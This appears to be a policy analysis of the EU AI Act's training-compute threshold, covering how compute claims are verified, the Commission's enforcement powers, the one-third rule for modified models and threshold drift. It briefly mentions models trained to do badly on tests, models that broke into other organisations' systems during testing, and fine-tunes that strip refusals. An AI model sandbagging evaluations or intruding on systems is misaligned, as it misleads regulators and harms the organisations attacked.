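Such records usually give only an upper limit on training compute. A customer that rents 16,384 H100s for 60 days could perform about 3.4 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, but it may have used half of that capacity to serve its own users. Rental records are therefore more useful for showing that a provider stayed below the threshold than for showing that it crossed it. A company that rented 2,000 H100s for the same period could have performed at most about 4 × 10^24 operations on them at that utilisation. The Commission would still need to know whether the company had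 used other clusters, because a developer could split its work among several cloud companies, as Erben and colleagues warn.

Erben and colleagues consider this check technically feasible but legally difficult. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or rely on cooperation from other governments, especially the United States. The check is also less useful when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or the same. As an alternative, they suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to support their own figures. Developers with something to hide would not take part, though honest ones close to the threshold might find the scheme useful.

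The Commission could also use a model's benchmark scores to estimate how much pre-training compute it probably needed, without any internal records. Scaling laws relate a model's compute to its prediction error, and researchers have linked that error to benchmark scores, so the estimate works backwards from scores to compute. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the threshold.

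However, a high score is only weak evidence of false reporting. Better data, more efficient training methods or distillation from a larger model can produce strong results while keeping the compute that counts toward the threshold relatively low. A developer could also hide a model's capabilities by training it to do badly on tests, or by submitting a different version from the one it sells. Surprisingly good results are still useful to the Commission because, even if the declared compute is correct, the model may be capable enough for the Commission to designate it.

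### Finding models that nobody has notified

Cloud companies could help the Commission find training runs for models that providers haven't declared. They could check the identity of customers that rent very large amounts of compute, much as banks check their clients to prevent money laundering. They could also record who owns each customer and what it wants the compute for, and give this information to the Commission on request. A 2023 US executive order included a basic version of this scheme for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As with billing records, the EU would have limited power over companies abroad.

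Regulators could also map the world's large computing clusters. Erben and colleagues list company announcements, compulsory reports by cluster owners, chip sales, energy use and satellite images as sources of information. Meta, for instance, announced that it would acquire 350,000 H100s. Mapping is made easier by the fact that few companies own clusters large enough for such training, and the clusters are concentrated in a few places. But only a minority of clusters and chip sellers are in the EU. The study also recommends the more intrusive methods only as a last resort against companies suspected of persistent fraud.

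A map would also need to include fairly small clusters. The US order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days, and one with 10,000 H100s reaches it in a month. A reporting rule copied from the US order would therefore miss many clusters that could train a model above the threshold, and such clusters become more common as chips improve.

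Employees may be the best source of evidence about deliberate concealment, since they can reveal false records or an undisclosed model. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches. The AI Office has opened a secure reporting tool for people who work with model providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build products on general-purpose models also have a channel, though they will rarely know how much compute went into those models.

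Erben and colleagues leave open whether the directive gives enough protection for this purpose. It may do little for an engineer employed in California or Beijing, and most of the relevant training teams probably work under non-EU employment laws.

Outside researchers can also help. Estimates like those in Epoch AI's database can be accurate when a company publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. For a closed model, researchers may have to guess both, and an estimate uncertain by a factor of two or more can't show whether a model near the threshold has crossed it. The AI Office can still use such an estimate to decide which models to look into.

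The strongest proposed method would build verification into the chips. Each chip would log its activity, inspectors would examine the logs, and regulators would track chips from the factory onwards. In principle, this could expose understated compute and undeclared runs. Erben and colleagues point out that the technology does not yet exist and that a complete system would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

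### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use four formal powers against providers of general-purpose models:

- **Information:** Article 91 allows it to request documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- **Evaluation:** Article 92 allows it to test a model, either itself or through independent experts.
- **Corrective measures:** Article 93 allows it to require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
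- **Fines:** Article 101 allows it to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of a larger turnover exceeds €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, which includes failing to notify. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, it can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation. A provider that understates its compute in reply to a formal request therefore commits a separate offence. The Commission may reduce the fine if a provider has carried out its commitments under the Code of Practice.

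Information requests are the most useful of these powers for checking compute, since chip logs, token counts and energy records are documents that the provider holds. A model evaluation would reveal less, even though the implementing regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and for more if the evaluation requires it. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Evaluators could count the parameters exactly from the weights, but they couldn't tell how many tokens the provider had used in training or how much synthetic data it had discarded.

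The Commission's power to inspect company premises is less clear. Mondaq describes inspections and staff interviews as powers over AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that developed its underlying model. It doesn't list them among the powers over models. It is uncertain whether the Commission could use an inspection of a chatbot to examine the training records of the model behind it.

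The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". The Commission says it may use its formal powers when these talks are not enough. Before those powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use them with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations involved, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

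### How a case would proceed

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The European Commission can request information or evaluate a model before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. If there appears to have been a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, it can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. A missing notification might justify such measures if the model also seemed dangerous, but would hardly do so on its own.

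Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes with evidence. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A limited group of its outside lawyers and experts can generally see the full file under strict conditions. These access rules could matter in a dispute about compute if the Commission relied on a cloud company's records or on data from the provider's competitors.

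The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the five years start only when the breach ends. A failure to notify arguably continues until the provider files, so a company that missed the August 2025 deadline could not avoid a fine by waiting five years without filing. An information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, but the Commission must normally act within ten years in total, not counting any time when a court case suspends the limit.

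### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent information requests to AI companies, but sources disagree about the date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August, while the Mondaq briefing gives 29 August. The later date can't be right for the first requests, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. It may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29–30 August, quoted in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

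More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to TVN24, Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and a second group of about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. The Mondaq briefing says that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but Virkkunen's numbers fit the reported total better. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

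The safety questions followed incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. According to Mondaq, the AI Office asked how companies protect their models, arrange independent evaluations and monitor models after release. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

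None of the published accounts mentions a question about training compute or a missing notification, though the requests may have touched on classification indirectly. Mätzler infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have checked by now whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. Receiving only the copyright questions doesn't mean that the AI Office has accepted a company's compute estimate.

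According to Mondaq, providers of general-purpose models can be fined for ignoring a request for information. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which might suggest that answering was optional, and Mondaq does describe answering simple requests as optional for AI systems.

As of 11 October 2026, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law, and none of the reports up to that date mentions a fine or formal proceedings against a model provider.

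### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

Checking compute takes people who can read chip logs and follow an unfamiliar training method. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a reply by Virkkunen to the European Parliament that Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

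The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These will help it measure what a model can do, but not how much compute the provider used.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain considers the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team could probably check compute alone, since only a few companies train models anywhere near the threshold without having already notified the Commission. But the same staff also have to assess safety frameworks, investigate incidents and test models, so they may not prioritize checking a provider's claim to have used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

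## Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies start from another developer's model and train it further. Under Recital 97 of the Act, this can produce a new model, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify when that happens or who must then comply. Earlier Commission guidance, which PYMNTS quotes, called this "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications".

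The European Commission now treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from general EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

Since such a change is hard to judge, the Commission adds an indicative test, under which the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test applies only to companies other than the original provider, because the original provider's changes to its own model remain part of that model. As with any model, the duties apply only if the modifier also places the result on the EU market.

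Customising a product does not always modify the model inside it. Better prompts and access to tools count as changes to the surrounding system, according to *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre. Fine-tuning does modify the model, and so do pruning (removing parts of it) and unlearning (training it to lose specific knowledge).

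Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company trains all the parameters on ordinary text, it reaches that threshold at about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used.

If the original model has no systemic risk, the test uses the Commission's narrower compute count, which leaves out the generation of private synthetic data. If the original model has systemic risk, the test uses the cumulative count. The Commission presumably intends modifiers to use the same definition for the original model and the modification, since the ratio would mean little if the definitions differed.

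### When the modifier doesn't know the original figure

A provider must document its training compute for the AI Office, but the European Commission does not mention compute when it lists what providers must tell companies that build on their models. A company that modifies a model may therefore have to estimate the compute used to train the original.

If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

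| Original model | Modifier knows or can estimate its compute | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | Yes | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | Yes | 2 × 10^24 |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fixed limits are set as if the original model had only just reached the relevant threshold. A modifier whose compute stays below them will therefore almost always be below one third of the original model's actual training compute too. The exceptions are unusual models, such as one that the Commission designated as having systemic risk even though its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP.

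A modifier that cannot estimate the original model's training compute can face a much lower limit. Thomson Reuters, for example, used about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train Qwen3.5-397B further. That is less than a third of the original compute if Qwen's developers trained their model on more than about 13.5 trillion tokens. If Thomson Reuters could not estimate the original compute and Qwen3.5 has no systemic risk, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and Thomson Reuters would have used about 14 times that amount.

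A modifier also has to know which of the two fixed limits applies, since one is a hundred times the other. The Commission's list of models with systemic risk would show which applies if the list were public. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the one-third test can be hard to apply when the original model's training compute is unknown.

### What a modifier has to do

Recital 109 limits a modifier's general duties to the modification. The modifier's technical documentation needs to cover only what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data used for the change. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption.

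The rules are stricter if the original model has systemic risk. Once a modifier becomes the provider of a modified version, the European Commission presumes that this version also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, even if it added far less than 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the original model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the modifier adds 5 × 10^24. This exceeds the one-third limit of 4 × 10^24, so the modifier is a provider and has to notify, even though its own compute is only half the Act's threshold. The presumption makes sense because the modifier started with a model that already had high-impact capabilities, and further training does not usually remove them.

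The rule on reused weights leads to the same result here because it brings the modified model's cumulative total to 1.7 × 10^25. The separate presumption matters more when the modifier doesn't know the original compute, or when the total is below the threshold. If the Commission had designated a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and another company added 2.5 × 10^24, the total would be 8.5 × 10^24, but the company would still have to notify.

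The limit in recital 109 doesn't seem to apply to the systemic-risk duties. In its consultation draft of April 2025, the AI Office said explicitly that the modifier would have to assess the whole modified model afresh, using whatever information it had about the original. The final guidelines omit that statement, but they apply the limit only to documentation, copyright and the training summary. It would also be hard to test a few months of extra training separately from the model that received it.

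### Why the Commission chose a relative test

The draft set fixed thresholds for modifiers. They would have taken on the general duties above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the threshold then proposed for general-purpose models, and the systemic-risk duties above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model had systemic risk. Both figures were a third of a legal threshold, whereas the final version uses a third of the original model's own compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, nevertheless describes the threshold as unchanged.

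The European Commission reasons that a fixed compute limit would allow less new data for a large model than for a small one, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Under the draft's fixed limit of 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a company could have trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 62 billion tokens but a 405-billion-parameter model on only 1.2 billion, whereas a relative test treats the two models alike.

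The disadvantage is that the limit rises with the original model's training compute. A company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B without becoming a provider under the test, although a model trained from scratch with the same compute would be above the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission justifies the one-third limit partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change systemic risk. It cites no evidence that the provider could foresee the effects of a modification just below the limit.

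The final version also dropped a draft rule for modifications of models below the systemic-risk threshold. A modifier that knew or should have known the original model's compute would have had to add its own compute to that figure, and would have had the systemic-risk duties if the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office had included the rule because nobody would have previously assessed the systemic risks of such a model.

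In the final guidelines, the cumulative count still includes the compute used to train reused weights, but this matters to a modifier only once it has become a provider. This leaves a gap when the original model was trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If a company adds 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.02 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute. The modified model is above the threshold, but under the indicative test the company does not become a provider, so no new provider has to notify the Commission.

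The table compares the two versions, assuming that the modifier knows the original compute.

| Original model (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | April 2025 draft | Final one-third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^22 | Provider, general duties | Not a provider |
| 8 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Provider, systemic-risk duties | Not a provider |
| 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Provider, systemic-risk duties | Provider, systemic-risk duties |
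| 3.8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | Provider, systemic-risk duties | Not a provider |

The draft would have applied similar limits to the original provider's own updates to decide when a new version became a distinct model. The Commission dropped this test when it adopted its broad definition of a model's lifecycle.

The Commission does not explain whether, when several companies modify a model in turn, the "original model" is the first in the chain or the one each company started from. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, each adds less than one third of that model's compute, but the final model has about 2.2 times the compute of the first.

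The Commission accepted in July 2025 that few modifications might meet the test at that time, and called the test primarily forward-looking. In the draft, the AI Office had assumed that no modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. In its FAQ, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

### Who counts as the modifier

A company that downloads a model's weights and trains them on its own chips is clearly the modifier. The modifier is harder to identify when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, because the customer typically uploads examples and chooses some settings, while the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights on its own servers.

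The European Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier, and says control of the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the developer would often be the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. The new training would then be part of the lifecycle of the developer's model, and the customer would not become a provider however much compute it paid for.

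This isn't a firm rule. A customer that supplies trillions of tokens and designs the whole training process influences the result more than one that uploads a few hundred examples, even if neither can copy the weights. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later AI Office FAQ links the modifier's obligations to both how much the model was modified and operational control over the resulting system.

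### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, the maker of a coding tool since renamed Grok Build, passed the one-third limit within a year of the guidelines. In March 2026, it released a software-engineering model called Composer 2. After users found references to Kimi in the model, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. By his figure, Cursor added about three times the original compute, or nine times the one-third limit.

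Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. At that share, Cursor used 5.7 times the original model's compute, which is 17 times the one-third limit.

The training also seems to have changed the model's capabilities significantly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training on mostly code, then reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions. During reinforcement learning, both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts at each task rose. If the training had only made the model more consistent, the average would have risen but the best score would have stayed about the same.

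Cursor could argue that Composer is too specialised to be a general-purpose model, but the argument looks weak. The AI Office's draft guidelines gave a code-only model as an example that might not qualify for this reason, but the final guidelines omit the example and count code as text. Composer also started from a general model and can answer questions and write plans.

A rougher calculation suggests that Composer exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). That comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart from Cursor in which Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 each account for 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute. If those shares are right, the base took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the finished model about 4 × 10^25, four times the threshold.

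Both of these are secondary sources, and Cursor may count compute differently from the Commission. For example, if it measured chip time instead of operations, it would overstate its share, because chips run inefficiently when they generate text for reinforcement learning. But the total would fall below 10^25 only if Cursor overstated its own compute more than eightfold.

On these figures, Cursor became the provider of a model above the systemic-risk threshold if it offered Composer 2.5 in the EU, even though the Kimi base was below the threshold. There is no public record of whether Cursor notified the Commission.

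Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a training and hosting platform run by Fireworks AI, under a commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. This slightly complicates the question of who controlled the weights, but Cursor was still probably the modifier, since it designed the training and released the result under its own name. The Commission likewise treats a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository as the provider.

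The one-third rule won't apply to Cursor's next large model, because that model will be trained from scratch. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announcement describes a joint project with SpaceXAI to train this much larger model with ten times the total compute.

### Small modifications that change risk

A modification can make a model more dangerous without using much compute. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of the one-third limit. If those tokens taught the model to give expert help with biological weapons, they could increase risk far more than trillions of tokens of ordinary text would.

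Pacchiardi and colleagues give fine-tuning for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge as an example of a modification that could change whether a model poses systemic risk. They also point out that a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) can change while its capabilities stay the same. Fine-tuning that stopped a model from refusing dangerous requests would be one such change.

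Some methods also achieve more than others with the same compute. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices, which takes less compute than updating every parameter. Removing knowledge or skills is much easier than adding them. Compute may therefore be a poor predictor of behaviour, but the study includes no experiments that measure how much a small fine-tune raises risk.

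The Commission's underlying principle could cover such cases, because it includes significant changes in systemic risk and the one-third figure is only indicative. In its FAQ, however, the Commission presents the figure as the condition for becoming a provider. A company that relied on the FAQ could reasonably complain if the Commission later held it responsible for a very small fine-tune.

The original model's provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks only if that model has systemic risk. These may include risks from foreseeable fine-tuning by others. This safeguard is weaker for open-weight models because the provider can't withdraw downloaded copies.

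### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing how the original and modified models behave. Evaluators could do this in two ways.

**Capability profiles.** Evaluators test both models on tasks of increasing difficulty and give each model a level in four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the models is the sum of the differences between their levels. If the original has levels of 4, 3, 5 and 2 and the modified model has 4, 4, 5 and 4, the distance is 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The modified model would count as new if the distance exceeded a chosen threshold.

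The paper favours this sum over other measures of distance because successive changes add up, as long as they affect different capabilities or move each capability in the same direction. If three companies in turn each raised a capability by one level, the final model would be at a distance of 3 from the first. Measuring from the first model would therefore reveal a chain of small modifications that the one-third rule might miss.

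**Individual answers.** Evaluators give both models the same multiple-choice questions and compare the probabilities they assign to each option. One measure, Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), corrects for the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

**CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice with certainty, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. Suppose each question has four options and both models assign an average probability of 0.7 to the correct one. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 for correct answers plus 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 for wrong ones, or 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5.

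Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their broad abilities. But a fine-tune that taught a model only about biological weapons might hardly change a broad profile. Evaluators would be more likely to detect the change by comparing answers to specialised questions, as long as they had chosen the right subject. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities to the profile, but leave the details to future work.

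With either method, a modifier would not need to know the original model's compute, since it could test both models itself. The drawback, as with benchmarks, is that the modifier would have to train its model first. The paper predicts that the testing would be moderately burdensome, and it sets no thresholds because it treats setting them as a policy choice.

They therefore describe how to check whether an easily measured proxy, such as compute or the amount of data, works well enough. Researchers would apply a common method such as LoRA to several models, vary the amount of training, and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. If compute reliably predicted the change, regulators could set a compute limit for that method. The Commission bases its one-third figure on an "expectation" of significant change and cites no experiments of this kind.

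## Whether 10^25 FLOP still identifies the most advanced models

Because the standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the best models, the fixed threshold works as intended only if it stays fairly close to the largest training runs. It was close in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5.0 × 10^25, or five times the threshold.

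The largest known training run since then was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 50 times the threshold, and other developers have probably used more without disclosing it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026.

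### How many models exceed it

Epoch AI's published list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but it stops in mid-2025. Researchers compiled it by reviewing releases from companies with enough chips, searching leaderboards for high scores, and checking the most-downloaded large models. The 33 models come from 12 developers, which may explain why some reports in spring 2026 gave a count of 12 and others more than 30.

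The count of 33 models is uncertain. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of them and as speculative for ten. It also names 22 other models that are probably below the threshold but might not be. Two of the 33, both from the company Inflection, are at exactly 10^25 FLOP, and the Act's presumption applies only above that figure.

Where developers disclosed too little, the researchers often estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so it would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold.

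In 2024, developers announced about two models above the threshold each month, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that pace, there would be nearly 70 by December 2026. The actual number could be much higher because training budgets have grown. Fewer models would have duties under the Act by then, because some are not available in the EU and older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

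### The forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and left out 2024 because its records were incomplete. Their method has three steps:

1. **Project the total compute used for AI.** Past data suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, and a separate analysis of chip supply suggested 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a median of about 4.1.
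2. **Estimate the share used to train released models.** They assumed 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research experiments and to running finished models.
3. **Divide the training compute among models of different sizes.** They assumed that the largest model takes a set share of each year's training compute, and based the split among the other sizes on past years.

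The last step largely determines the result. In the past data, models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold range of sizes contained a similar number of models. As the largest runs grow, more of these ranges lie above a fixed threshold, and the number of new models above it rises every year.

| Threshold | Median by end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
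| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Their median forecast was that a steady 14 to 16 new models a year would use at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run.

The forecast has errors in both directions. The database omits many less prominent models, which makes the counts too low, especially far below the frontier, but the forecast also includes models that developers never offer in the EU. It leaves out modified models that become separate models under the Act.

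It is too early to tell whether the forecast is accurate. Epoch AI's count of 33 models in mid-2025 was close to the roughly 30 that Kumar and Manning started from. After mid-2025, developers would have to release an average of about three a month to reach 165 by the end of 2028. At the 2024 pace of two a month, the total would be about 117, which is inside the forecast's interval but near the bottom. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months, which would be much faster than the 2024 pace.

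Other forecasts also point to rapid growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give about 120 at the end of 2028, which is more than Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. Even for the start of 2027, Epoch AI's cautious and aggressive scenarios were far apart, at 10 and 80 models. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ran from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide to help the AI Office plan its staffing.

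### Why compute and capability drift apart

**More efficient algorithms.** Developers keep finding better architectures, data and training methods, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year. If the compute needed halves every year, a model as capable as the original GPT-4 that took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take only about 2.6 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as recent examples. They warn that nobody knows the rate of improvement at the frontier very well, because the experiments needed to measure it are too expensive.

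Developers have usually put efficiency savings into larger models rather than using less compute overall, so the largest training runs keep growing while weaker developers catch up with last year's results with less compute.

**Post-training.** More pre-training compute reliably makes a model better at predicting the next word. Compute predicts improvement less reliably in later stages such as reinforcement learning, where a modest amount can greatly improve a particular skill. Erben and colleagues report that compute weakly predicts average performance across many tasks and unreliably predicts performance on any single task. This matters for systemic risk because a dangerous ability, such as one in cyber offence, may correspond to a single task.

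The study considers what would happen if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving existing ones with little extra compute. Capabilities could then advance while total compute hardly changed, and a compute threshold would become useless. The study found no sign of this in early 2025. Some of the training done after the base model now uses a great deal of compute. Cursor says this stage accounted for 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5. This compute counts towards the threshold, so reinforcement learning weakens the rule less when it uses a lot of compute than it would if it used little.

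Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and often do better when these chains are longer. A dense model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to generate 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to generate 100,000, but its training compute is the same in both cases. Recital 111 covers only activities before deployment, so the compute a deployed model uses to generate answers doesn't count toward the threshold.

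Two models with the same training compute can therefore perform very differently, depending on how much compute they use for each answer. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores. Counting the compute used after release wouldn't be a good solution, because the total would depend mostly on how popular the model was, and the developer couldn't know it in advance.

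### Whether to raise or lower the figure

Because algorithms have improved, models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can now do what only the leading models could do in 2023. The threshold should fall if it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, but rise with the compute used in the largest training runs if it is meant to identify the leading models of the day.

The Act's moving standard for high-impact capabilities favours the second reading. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2026, even if it is no longer near the frontier. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about general-purpose models. On that view, there is more reason to watch new models with unfamiliar abilities than old ones that people have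 used for years.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the rule to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number that the AI Office could examine thoroughly. They also point out that a given ability may become less dangerous over time as society adapts to it, for example by using other AI models for defence.

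Their figure can be checked against the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have numerical estimates:

| Threshold | Models above it in mid-2025 | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 | 11 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | xAI, Anthropic |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered only two of these models in mid-2025, far fewer than the study's target. Some models without compute estimates, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, might also have exceeded that threshold. Under Epoch AI's median projection, it would cover about 30 models by the start of 2027, which is more than the target. A 10^26 threshold would therefore have met the target for perhaps a year.

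The study therefore treats updating the threshold as no less important than setting its level. It suggests twice-yearly reviews of the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and evidence on efficiency. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, each review would have to allow for roughly a doubling before the next one. A threshold of 10^26 set in mid-2025 and raised at that rate would be around 10^27 by the end of 2026.

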